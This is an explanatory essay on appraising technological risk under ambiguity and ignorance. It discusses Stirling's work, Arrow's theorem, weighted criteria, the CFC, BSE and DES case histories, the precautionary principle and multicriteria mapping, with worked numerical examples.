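| Question | What the regulator compares it with | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this safe? | A legal limit of, say, 4 cases | Yes |
| Is this worse than what we have now? | The older insecticide | No |
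| What would be safest? | Every known way of controlling the pest | Crop rotation |
| Is this the best option? | Every known way, on every outcome that matters | It depends how much income farmers lose by rotating crops, and how much that matters |
| Do we need this? | Doing without it | It depends how much damage the pest does, and who bears the loss |

Stirling says that regulators routinely ask only whether a product is worse than current practice, or even than the worst current practice. This is easy to answer because it needs only one comparison, but it can let through a long series of products that are each slightly better than a bad one. Asking for the safest option can also lead to harm. If the regulator rejects the insecticide because crop rotation would be safer, and most farmers then keep using the older product, more people will be poisoned.

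The comparison with current practice can also go out of date. Farmers in the trials had sprayed most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. GM maize did well partly because atrazine was so harsh, so critics could reasonably ask how the GM crop would compare with whatever farmers used next.

### Ellsberg, vague words and moral uncertainty

Economists usually use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about probabilities. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, but the player does not know the mixture in the second. The player names a colour and wins £100 by drawing it. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to name. Probabilities alone cannot explain this preference, because red and black would each need less than an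 even chance in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to one.

Dow quotes the economists Colin Camerer and Martin Weber, who define ambiguity as uncertainty about a probability that arises because relevant, knowable information is missing. Ellsberg's game fits this definition, since anyone who emptied the second urn could work out the chances. Stirling would call it uncertainty, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

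Ambiguity is also different from vagueness, which people can resolve by agreeing on a definition. A farmer and a beekeeper may understand each other and still disagree about whether the law should define "serious harm to wildlife" as the loss of a tenth of the bees or half of them. A more precise definition cannot settle their disagreement, because they disagree about which definition to adopt.

Ambiguity is a disagreement between people, each of whom may have no doubts. Stirling and colleagues borrow the phrase "contradictory certainties" for this. Some of these disagreements are not mainly moral, such as the one about which variety to compare with GM beet. Ambiguity also differs from moral uncertainty, which one person can have alone. For example, a minister might be unsure whether a bee's death matters in itself or only because bees pollinate crops.

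### Interpretative and normative ambiguity

*A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning* (Renn and Klinke, 2013) divides ambiguity into two kinds. One, interpretative ambiguity, arises when people draw different but legitimate conclusions from the same observations, for instance about whether an effect is adverse. If rats that eat the insecticide develop slightly larger livers, toxicologists can agree on what the livers weigh and still disagree about whether the growth is damage or a harmless adaptation.

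Normative ambiguity concerns what people should tolerate, including disputes about ethics, quality of life and how to share risks and benefits. Renn and Klinke's examples include passive smoking, nuclear power and genetic screening before birth. They say that more knowledge does not necessarily reduce either kind of ambiguity.

The distinction helps decide who should deal with a dispute. Renn's *White Paper on Risk Governance* (2005), written for the International Risk Governance Council, assigns interpretative ambiguity to experts and normative ambiguity to the officials who manage the risk, who organise a debate about values. In its example of bicycle helmets, some countries leave the choice to cyclists and others do not, even though the paper considers the statistics straightforward. That is fair for what a helmet does in a crash, but the effects of a helmet law are harder to predict because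 some people might cycle less.

Renn's paper also argues that anyone may raise a concern, and that officials should not dismiss it just because experts find it irrational. But it holds that people with relevant knowledge should judge how far a product causes the feared effect, and it rejects giving intuition equal standing with systematic observation. Under this approach, parents could have raised the alleged link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but they would not have had an equal say on whether it existed.

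The interpretative category is less clear-cut than the normative one. Renn and Klinke include low doses of radiation in it, yet much of that dispute is about how likely cancer is, which Stirling would class as uncertainty. One of the white paper's remedies also suggests that the category includes some uncertainty. The remedy is a curve showing the probability that losses will exceed each possible amount, such as the damage to homes in Seattle from an earthquake, with a margin of error. The curve is useful when experts disagree about probabilities, but it would not help toxicologists decide whether a larger liver is harmful. Even the liver dispute might end if long studies showed that the affected rats later fell ill, so some interpretative ambiguity is temporary.

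Renn and Stirling both recommend public participation for normative disputes, but for different purposes. Renn (2018), in *Inclusive Resilience*, discusses "designer babies", where people may object to the goal of improving human performance as well as to the social risks of altering human genes. Listing higher intelligence as a benefit would take a side in that dispute. Renn wants participants to look for shared values and agree on how to reach a binding decision that the losers can accept. Stirling distrusts exercises that aim at consensus and would map the disagreement. Mapping is the better way to start, because nobody can know which values people share before recording what they think. But a country needs one law on editing embryos, and Renn says more about how people who disagree might come to accept it.

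### Arrow's theorem

Stirling supports his case with a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A made-up choice between three ways of controlling a pest shows the problem behind this result.

- **A** is seed coated with a new insecticide. Workers hardly touch the chemical, but it stays in the soil for years.
- **B** is the release of wasps that kill the pest, with some spraying when they fail. It does the least damage to wildlife and costs the most.
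- **C** is an older spray. It is cheap and breaks down within days, but workers breathe it in.

| | Health | Ecology | Livelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A committee might prefer whichever option does better on two of the three criteria. But A beats B on health and livelihoods, B beats C on health and ecology, and C beats A on ecology and livelihoods, so the committee still can't rank the three options.

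Whoever sets the agenda can exploit this. If the committee first compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with C and A, it chooses B.

Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority rule. He was looking for a method that turns several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, in which an option that beats B also beats everything B beats. He set four conditions:

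1. The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If one option is above another in every ranking, it is above it in the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of two options depends only on how the separate rankings order those two, and not on any third option.
4. No single ranking always decides the result, whatever the others are.

No method can meet all four conditions. Arrow was writing about individuals' preferences, but each ranking can also come from a criterion such as health. Morreau notes that Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the theorem to industrial decisions in 1986.

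In his *Nature* comment, Stirling concludes that under ambiguity, scientific analysis is not guaranteed to lead to a single policy answer. He goes further and calls definitive science-based decisions "a fundamental contradiction in terms".

The theorem does not support that second claim, because a method that fails in some cases can still give a clear answer in others. If A were best on health, ecology and livelihoods, the committee could simply choose it. Cycles also cannot arise among an odd number of people if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Someone who wants a strict limit on residues, for example, would normally prefer a moderate limit to a loose one. The pest-control rankings do not fit this pattern, because the middle option of three would never come last, and A, B and C each come last on one criterion. Morreau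 (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about the standard version of the cycle.

*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) describes a similar argument among philosophers about how scientists choose between theories. Scientists want theories that are accurate, simple and broad in scope, but they interpret and weight these criteria differently. Some philosophers treat the criteria as voters and apply Arrow's theorem. Others reply that the criteria can rank real theories in only a few ways, so the first condition is too demanding. Regulators could make the same objection when they appraise a particular product. But an agency that wants one procedure for all future products has more reason to accept the condition, because it cannot know which rankings will come up.

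### What weights can settle

Arrow's method also uses very little information. It uses the fact that A is healthier than B, but not whether the difference is one poisoning or a thousand. Arrow left this information out deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, and argued that a planner may be justified in using measures of welfare that can be compared between people.

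For criteria, the equivalent is to score each option and then decide how many points on ecology make up for a point lost on health. Suppose the committee agrees on these scores out of 100:

| | Health | Ecology | Livelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coated seed | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| B: wasps | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| C: older spray | 20 | 60 | 90 |

The committee can now multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. This always produces a consistent ranking, so the cycle disappears, and Arrow's theorem does not rule out a unique answer. But the answer depends on the weights:

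| Weights for health, ecology and livelihoods | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 63.3 | 56.7 | B |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 67.5 | 65 | 47.5 | A |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 62.5 | 55 | 65 | C |

The effect of equal weights depends on the scales, so they are not neutral. If the committee had scored livelihoods out of 200 and left the other scales alone, equal weights would have made C the best option. People who disagreed about health, ecology and livelihoods will now disagree about the weights or the scales, and they cannot settle that disagreement with the measurements. Stirling's more modest claim that scientific analysis cannot guarantee a unique answer therefore still holds.

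A decision analyst could accept all this and say that someone has to set the weights, so they should do it openly. Renn's white paper proposes that, ideally, experts provide the evidence and politically legitimate decision-makers provide the weights. This is a good reply, and the minister does not even need exact weights. If ecology counts for 25 per cent, wasps are best when livelihoods count for less than 12.5 per cent, coated seed is best between 12.5 and about 47 per cent, and the older spray is best above that. An analyst who reports these turning points has opened up the choice using an ordinary weighted sum. Multicriteria mapping uses the same arithmetic but lets each participant choose the criteria and weights.

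Weights deal much better with ranking than with the other kinds of ambiguity. They apply only to the criteria on the list, so control of seed has a weight of zero if the analyst has left it out. A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. A community whose food culture depends on a local variety of maize may reject that assumption. The analyst could rule out any option that threatens the maize, but other people would then ask why this concern gets a veto and theirs does not. The livelihoods score could also be the same whether every farmer loses a little or one village loses everything.

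### Averaging over moral views

Some philosophers who study moral uncertainty propose averaging over moral views as well. The decision-maker assigns each view a probability of being correct, multiplies it by the value that the view gives an option, and adds up the results. Suppose a minister is 60 per cent confident that bees matter only as pollinators, which would make approving an insecticide worth £50 a hectare. The minister is 40 per cent confident that bees also matter in themselves, which would make approval worth −£60. The average is:

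0.6 × £50 + 0.4 × (−£60) = £6 a hectare

On these figures, the minister should approve the product. But if the loss under the second view were £100, the average would be −£10. To choose between £60 and £100, the minister has to express both moral views on one scale, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. Comparing points on health with points on ecology raises the same difficulty.

Another problem is deciding whose probabilities to use. With the original values, a minister who gave the two views equal probability would get an average of −£5 and refuse the product. This method may be sensible for one unsure person, but a public body would have to choose whose confidence to use, and the beekeeper and the farmer may each be certain. It could count how many citizens hold each view, but that would be a kind of vote. A vote might be a legitimate way to decide, but its authority would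 come from democracy rather than the calculation.

### Ambiguity in research practice

In *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science*, Lazurko, Haider and colleagues (2023) ask what researchers should do about ambiguity in their own studies. They complain that researchers who work with officials and local people usually avoid the subject or try to reduce the ambiguity. They draw on critical systems thinking, a branch of management science whose practitioners noticed that a change that looks like an improvement may stop looking like one when someone redraws the system's boundary.

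In their framework, Reflexive Boundary Critique, researchers examine how their own background affects what they notice, what their study leaves out, and whose view of the problem it strengthens. An entomologist studying the insecticide might ask why the study covers bees but not farm workers, who would have designed it differently, and which side will use the results. The entomologist could do this with little effort before the fieldwork starts, while the workers can still be added.

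The framework is harder to use for classifying disputes. Lazurko and colleagues deliberately avoid a fixed definition of ambiguity, and describe it as something that keeps emerging as people study and intervene in complex systems. An adviser choosing between paying for another field trial and holding a public meeting needs a more precise test, such as whether people would still disagree after a perfect trial.

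They also advise researchers to accept that some views of a problem cannot be merged. In one of their examples, the designers of an Australian scheme for monitoring natural resources put Indigenous methods at its centre so that scientists would not simply absorb Indigenous knowledge into their own categories. This made the scheme more legitimate in the eyes of Indigenous rangers, but harder for some non-Indigenous scientists, planners and officials to understand. Hakkarainen and Lazurko (2025), in *Entanglements of knowledge and action in sustainability science*, consider how far researchers should go in trying to change society themselves, including through advocacy and activism. A researcher who campaigns for one side can still describe the other side's view fairly, but readers will want to know about the campaigning before they rely on the description.

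## Ignorance: when important outcomes are unforeseen

Stirling uses the term ignorance for cases where nobody has foreseen an important outcome. The farmer and the beekeeper can argue about dead bees because both know that the insecticide kills them. In the 1960s, nobody could have argued this way about refrigerators and the ozone layer, because nobody had suggested that the gas in a refrigerator could destroy ozone.

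An unforeseen outcome can be very likely. Ozone loss was close to certain once factories were making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year, but nobody had foreseen it. By contrast, an engineer who puts the chance of a dam bursting at one in a million has already thought of it and can design against it.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes institutional ignorance, where someone in society has the relevant knowledge but the decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. Better communication can remedy institutional ignorance. Responding to societal ignorance requires research, and technologies that people can change if the research reveals problems.

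In *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos* (Stirling, 2009), the Spanish version of a 2007 article, Stirling names three problems that began as cases of plain ignorance: the ozone hole, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) and endocrine-disrupting chemicals. For the first two, he cites case histories from a collection he helped edit for the agency.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

In 1929 Thomas Midgley of General Motors surveyed possible refrigerants and recommended two chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as efficient, non-toxic and non-flammable. They improved on earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which could burn, explode or poison people when they leaked, according to Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*.

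The British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs on a voyage towards Antarctica in 1971 and found them all the way south. He was using them to trace the movement of air and had no environmental worry about them. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, gave the warning. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

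Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can attack another ozone molecule. Molina and Rowland needed only four months, because other scientists had already published all the data.

Midgley had checked for the dangers that people associated with refrigerants, and CFCs passed because they hardly react with anything. That stability also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. Joe Farman, who later helped discover the ozone hole, doubts that an earlier warning would have succeeded. In the European Environment Agency's *Halocarbons, the ozone layer and the precautionary principle*, he says critics would have pointed out that ozone outnumbers CFCs at the relevant heights by at least 10,000 to one.

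The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1977, on a "reasonable expectation" of harm. In the early 1980s computer models predicted only small losses of ozone. In 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported losses over Antarctica far worse than any prediction, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Molina and Rowland had therefore removed only part of the ignorance. A second surprise was that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, as the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*).

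### BSE

British farmers had long used cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. In 1979 a Royal Commission warned that the practice could spread disease and recommended minimum standards for processing the remains. A new government dropped the proposed regulations as unnecessary. Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986.

Officials at the agriculture ministry saw at once that BSE might infect people, but they thought the chance was acceptably small because scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, was not known to harm people. Domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, began to catch BSE in 1990. In March 1996 the government's advisers concluded that contaminated food was the most likely cause of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain.

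Stirling's term "ignorance" fits the arrival of BSE in cattle better than the danger to people, which officials had identified from the start. Officials were partly responsible for their later ignorance. The ministry began to study whether cows passed BSE to their calves only in 1989, and whether scrapie-infected feed could cause BSE only in 1996. In June 1990 the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe", although the government's advisers had said the previous month that nobody could rule out a risk.

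About 1,200 visibly sick animals had been recorded by mid-1988, and most of them became human food. Compensating farmers for these animals would have cost about £1.5 million, according to the European Environment Agency. Removing them would have been cheap, but it would not have ended the danger because other infected cattle had no symptoms. Slaughtering almost the whole British herd might have cost £12–15 billion.

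### Endocrine disruptors

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones. The clearest human case is diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1947 to prevent miscarriage. Researchers had reported cancers in laboratory animals as early as 1938. In 1948 the physician Bernard Laplan, who believed that DES worked, warned that it might have hidden effects on the child's reproductive system. A large trial in 1953 found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors kept prescribing it.

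In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. The US drug regulator withdrew approval of DES for use in pregnancy seven months later.

Nobody had run long-term safety tests, and most doctors thought the placenta protected the foetus. The harm also appeared about 20 years later, in someone other than the patient. Dolores Ibarreta and Shanna Swan, writing for the European Environment Agency, estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer. They think it might have gone unnoticed if the cases had not all come to one hospital. The doses were far higher than the amounts people receive from chemicals in the environment, so the DES case is not evidence that such traces are harmful.

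Of the three histories, only CFCs are a clear case of societal ignorance. With BSE and DES, someone had suspected something close to the eventual harm, but people in authority disregarded the suspicion or did not investigate it.

### False alarms

All three stories are told in hindsight. Historians remember Laplan because DES turned out to be dangerous, and they would probably not have written about a doctor who worried in 1948 about a drug that proved harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the European Environment Agency's cases are false negatives, meaning real dangers that governments failed to act on. According to the agency's *More or less precaution?*, only 5 of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

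The missing figure is the share of warnings that prove correct. Suppose acting on a warning costs £10 million, and acting early on a correct one saves £200 million. Acting on every warning then saves money overall if more than 5 per cent (10 ÷ 200) are correct. If 10 out of 100 are correct, acting on all of them costs £1 billion and saves £2 billion. If only 2 are correct, it costs the same but saves £400 million.

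Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged only four to be genuine examples: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They classed most of the others as real risks, unresolved questions, or alarms that regulators had not acted on.

This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of needless regulations, but it does not give the missing share. A warning that regulators ignored is still a false alarm if the danger was not real. Companies may also abandon a harmless product before regulators act, which leaves no case to study. Even a successful precaution can look like a false alarm, because the harm never appears.

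The ozone story includes a partly false alarm. Around 1970 scientists feared that water vapour from supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, but Schummer reports that the effect proved very small. Concern about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust was better founded. The United States abandoned its supersonic airliner, and the debate had the benefit of preparing the American public for the campaign against CFCs.

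### Lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

World production of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, by which time people relied on the gases for refrigeration, air conditioning, sprays and foam. Such reliance can contribute to lock-in, where an early technological choice becomes hard to reverse and crowds out alternatives. Companies build factories for the chosen technology, engineers train on it, other products depend on it, and its rivals lose customers and research funding.

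David Collingridge, of Aston University in England, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time unforeseen harm appears, changing the technology has become expensive and slow.

Lock-in can also affect the remedy. Thirteen groups of companies made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs, and they were content to close old factories if they had time to profit from chemically similar replacements. The negotiators agreed to this condition. An international fund for developing countries then spent most of its money on replacing CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, so those countries needed more money to replace the HCFCs.

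Official statements can create a similar trap. Once British ministers had declared beef safe, any new control suggested that it had not been. In 1989 officials discussed the danger that meat stripped from the bone by machine could contain infected nerve tissue, and agreed not to raise the issue.

Still, a technology may be less entrenched than it looks. Farman reports that industry replaced CFCs much faster than had seemed possible, and that careless working practices had released large amounts unnecessarily.

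### What the responses cost

Monitoring can detect a harm that nobody predicted, as long as someone measures the right thing. The scientists who found the ozone hole were doing research for another purpose. General monitoring often costs money for years without result, and governments tend to neglect it. The European Union had a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and spent only about 3 per cent of it on their possible hazards. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun, which is a serious weakness if the cause persists.

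Regulators can estimate persistence in advance. If a gas has an atmospheric lifetime of L years and emissions stop, the share left after t years is:

share left = e^(−t ÷ L)

Methyl chloroform, a solvent that also damages ozone, has a lifetime of about 5 years, so 2 per cent remains after 20 years. CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so 82 per cent remains after 20 years and 37 per cent after a century. A regulator in 1930 who preferred short-lived chemicals could have limited the damage without knowing anything about ozone, but this preference would also have kept flammable and poisonous refrigerants in kitchens for longer.

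Flexibility usually has an upfront cost. Suppose a factory that can switch to another chemical costs £10 million more to build, but would save £80 million if a switch became necessary. The extra spending pays off if the chance of needing to switch is above 12.5 per cent (10 ÷ 80). But nobody can calculate the chance that an unimagined hazard will force a switch. An analyst could instead look at how often companies have had to replace similar chemicals, although the answer depends on which chemicals count as similar. Short licences also give the government flexibility, but they discourage companies from investing.

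Keeping several technologies in use limits the damage when one of them fails. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* recommends fewer technological "monopolies" such as asbestos and CFCs. Using several technologies also means smaller production runs, more products to test and, in some cases, continued use of an inferior option. Variety helps little if the alternatives share a weakness, as CFCs and HCFCs did. The agency admits that too much precaution can mean lost innovation and lines of research.

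In two experiments on mobile phones and their masts, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, found that precautionary measures could increase people's concern and lower their trust in health protection. This partly supports the British officials' fear of alarming the public about beef, but they lost more trust in the end by giving false reassurance.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

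Many governments justify such measures by the precautionary principle, which has several versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but governments can still weigh costs. *Precautions & nature* describes weak versions like this as ones "to which no reasonable person could object".

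The European Commission's 2000 version of the precautionary principle requires "reasonable grounds for concern", and regulators should review their measures as new data arrive, according to *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019). A 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States produced a stronger statement. According to *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making*, it calls for precautions whenever an activity could seriously harm health, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

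Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle applies to its strong versions. In a passage quoted by *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, he writes that "risks are on all sides", so the principle forbids both action and inaction. For instance, a ban on CFCs in 1930 would have left people with refrigerators that could poison them.

### Peterson and Stirling in *EMBO Reports*

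In 2007 the journal *EMBO Reports* published opposing articles by Stirling and the philosopher Martin Peterson. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, begins with a 2006 drug trial in London in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving an antibody called TGN1412. British regulators attributed the reactions to an unprecedented biological effect. Peterson thinks such accidents will happen again but that trials must continue, because they are the only way to learn what a drug does to people. A principle against proceeding without sufficient knowledge would forbid most trials.

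He adds a more general argument. Most formulations are too vague to tell anyone what to do, and a precise one would conflict with rational choice. He lists four conditions that cannot all hold:

- **Dominance:** an act that is at least as good as another in every circumstance, and better in one, is preferable.
- **Archimedes:** if a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
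- **Total order:** people can rank all the acts consistently.
- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to cause a fatal outcome, the other is preferable, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad.

The Archimedes and precaution conditions contradict each other. Suppose drug A kills 1 patient in 1,000 and gives 10 per cent a fever, while drug B gives 20 per cent a fever. By the Archimedes condition, there is some lower death rate for B, say 0.9 in 1,000, at which B is as good as A. By the precaution condition, B is better than A at any death rate below 1 in 1,000, including 0.9.

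Peterson would give up the precautionary principle, and he is right to reject this version, which would let the smallest reduction in the chance of death outweigh any amount of other suffering. But he calls it a minimal condition that every plausible version implies, and the Rio wording does not imply it, because its call for cost-effective measures leaves room for trade-offs. The condition also requires people to know which act is more likely to be fatal, and they may not know this under ignorance. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, also disputes Peterson's account of the principle and questions the Archimedes condition where people cannot compare the harms.

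Stirling replies that precaution is a general principle that gives human health and the environment the benefit of the doubt, and was never meant to be a decision rule. He thinks it is mainly useful in appraisal. He lists 17 features of a precautionary appraisal, including looking for gaps in knowledge, examining the claimed benefits, comparing alternatives and considering reversibility. A regulator who examined the claimed benefits of DES would have found that it did not work. Stirling concedes that applying all 17 to every product would cost too much. He also says in his 2016 paper that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, so an appraisal of a drug trial would have to count the patients who stay ill without the drug.

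This answers the charge that precaution forbids clinical trials, but not for the Wingspread version, because a company can hardly prove a drug safe before the trial that would show whether it is. Stirling's own version also goes beyond appraisal. If the evidence is evenly balanced, giving health the benefit of the doubt settles the decision, and he says that a serious and unmistakable threat should create a presumption in favour of preventive measures. That presumption needs a defence, including an account of what is lost by acting on a false alarm.

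Peterson accepts precaution as a guide to belief. He thinks risk assessors should sooner suspect a safe substance than trust a dangerous one, and says it could therefore be rational to believe that a new substance is dangerous until science shows it to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of a reversed burden of proof. In practice, though, he is close to Stirling. The organisers of the London trial gave all six volunteers the antibody at almost the same time. Peterson thinks a more suspicious team would have spaced out the doses, and Stirling's list would have led them to consider doing so. Waiting to see how the first volunteer reacted would have made the trial longer, but the other five need not have received the antibody.

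## Multicriteria mapping: showing how rankings depend on assumptions

Stirling describes a precautionary appraisal as one that compares a product with its alternatives. People often rank the same alternatives differently, and in the 1990s Stirling developed multicriteria mapping to record how and why. A researcher interviews participants, usually one at a time, and each ranks the options by their own standards. The researcher then reports the rankings side by side.

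Multicriteria mapping uses the same kind of weighted sum that the committee used for its three ways of controlling a pest. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* explains that in ordinary multicriteria analysis, analysts calculate an overall value for each option and then test how sensitive the result is. Multicriteria mapping produces a separate set of values for each participant, and the researcher does not have to merge them.

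### The interview

*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes an interview that usually takes about two hours. The participant reviews the options, chooses criteria, scores the options and weights the criteria, then looks at the resulting ranking and can go back to change any earlier step.

The options are different ways of reaching one broad aim, such as managing a city's waste more sustainably. Researchers define a few core options that everyone must judge, so that the rankings have some options in common. Participants can also add their own. Coburn and colleagues want participants to be "in the driving seat", and admit that the core options compromise this.

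Participants then name the criteria they would use to tell a good option from a bad one. The manual advises researchers not to supply a list, because even an optional one could influence the answers. It suggests starting with three or four criteria and gives about twelve as the practical limit for a typical interview.

Scoring takes longest, between an hour and an hour and a half. The participant gives every option two scores on each criterion, one pessimistic and one optimistic, with higher scores for better performance. The gap between them may reflect missing information, conditions that vary from place to place, or a choice between reasonable assumptions. Someone might give a wind farm 40 for cost if interest rates are high and 70 if they are low. The interviewer records these conditions, which make the results conditional as well as plural. Coburn and colleagues think these notes matter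 at least as much as the numbers.

The last task is to weight the criteria. Each weight should express how much the difference between the best and worst options on that criterion matters, because nobody can sensibly say whether safety matters more than cost without knowing how much of each is at stake. If all the options are about equally safe, even a very cautious person might give safety a small weight.

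Participants can adjust the weights until the ranking looks right to them, and some may work backwards from the answer they want. The manual instructs interviewers to allow this, ask for reasons, and privately note any suspicion of tactics after the interview. This is sensible if the aim is to record someone's view accurately, but it means the final ranking is not independent evidence for that view.

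Some objections don't fit into a weighted sum. A participant who thinks that no saving could justify a certain harm can turn the objection into a principle and mark each option acceptable or unacceptable. The participant then rejects any option that fails even one principle, however well it scores on everything else. A principle can also set a minimum, so that someone trades safety against cost above a certain level of safety but rejects any option below it.

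Coburn and colleagues expect many economists to call such absolute rules irrational. They reply that a dictionary places every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow, and nobody finds that irrational. The comparison shows that a ranking can be consistent without trade-offs, but not that a particular rule is wise. A rule that sets a minimum level, for instance, excludes an option just below that level, even though one just above it can rank first.

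### A worked example

Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2013), in *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, give the formula for an option's overall performance:

R_i = Σ_c S_ic · W_c

Here S_ic is the score of option i on criterion c, W_c is the weight of that criterion, and Σ_c means summing over all criteria. The researcher calculates the sum once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, which gives each option a range of totals.

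Suppose a doctor and a treasurer are judging two options, X and Y, and agree on all the scores. A high cost score means the option is cheap.

| | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40–60 | 70–90 |
| Y | 70–80 | 30–50 |

The doctor weights safety at 0.7 and cost at 0.3, and the treasurer does the reverse. For the doctor, X's pessimistic result is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49. The other results are calculated the same way.

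| | X | Y | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 49–69 | 58–71 | Y |
| Treasurer | 61–81 | 42–59 | X |
| Average of the two | 55–75 | 50–65 | X |

A minister who saw only the average would choose X without learning that one of the two advisers preferred Y. The ranges also show how firm each preference is. For the treasurer, X at its worst (61) scores higher than Y at its best (59). The doctor's preference for Y is less firm, because X at its best (69) scores higher than Y at its worst (58).

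The minister can also ask which weights would change the ranking. With these scores, X wins in every case if safety has less than a third of the total weight, and Y wins in every case if safety has more than about 86 per cent. Between those weights, the ranking depends on how well each option performs within its range. If both perform at the middle of their ranges, Y overtakes X when safety has about 62 per cent of the weight.

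Before weighting, the current software also rescales each criterion so that the lowest score any option received becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The doctor still prefers Y (0.53–0.80, against 0.20–0.65 for X) and the treasurer still prefers X (0.47–0.85, against 0.23–0.53 for Y). But the averages are now almost tied, at 0.33–0.75 for X and 0.38–0.67 for Y. The treasurer's two ranges also overlap slightly, so X is no longer certain to win.

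This happens because the options differ by up to 40 points on safety and 60 on cost, and rescaling treats these differences as equal, so each point of safety counts for more than before. Rescaling is the right choice if participants took the weights to be about the difference between best and worst, as the manual intends. But a minister who relied on the average would see either a clear lead for X or hardly any, depending on a technical step that neither adviser had discussed.

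Coburn and colleagues warn against such averages, partly because of the problem that Arrow's theorem describes. They suggest a chart that compares two options at a time, with one coloured cell for each participant. A cell is blue if both the pessimistic and optimistic results favour one option and red if both favour the other, with a darker shade for a larger difference. For X and Y, the chart would show the disagreement as one blue cell and one red cell.

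They also describe a way to add up these comparisons into a "merit order", a single list of options from best to worst, which fits awkwardly with their warning. In their example, participants from several European countries judged six policies on antimicrobial resistance, in which germs stop responding to drugs. The order was broadly similar across countries, but Greek participants favoured the "protected market" policy notably more than German, Spanish or British ones did. The researchers could see this difference only after splitting the list by country.

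### GM crops in the late 1990s

*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) describes the Unilever-funded study of GM crops as a pilot of the method. Twelve senior specialists judged six ways of growing oilseed rape, some with GM varieties and some without, so they were answering a broader question than whether a GM crop was safe.

According to the University of Sussex's *Case studies*, the specialists came from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations. Christine Drury, then Unilever's strategy director, worked on the study with Stirling, a former Greenpeace campaigner, and Mayer, the head of GeneWatch. Their different interests in the result probably made it harder for any one of them to steer the study unnoticed.

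The specialists disagreed about how GM crops compared with the alternatives, and the study presented their rankings separately instead of combining them into a recommendation. Civil servants dismissed these plural results, but Mowlam, by Stirling's account, welcomed them.

Stirling and Mayer claimed only "modest insights" for policy and put more emphasis on showing that the method was workable, which is fair for a pilot. The study showed that specialists on opposing sides would complete the same exercise and explain their numbers. But with only twelve participants, it could not show how common each ranking was among specialists, let alone among farmers or shoppers, whom it did not interview.

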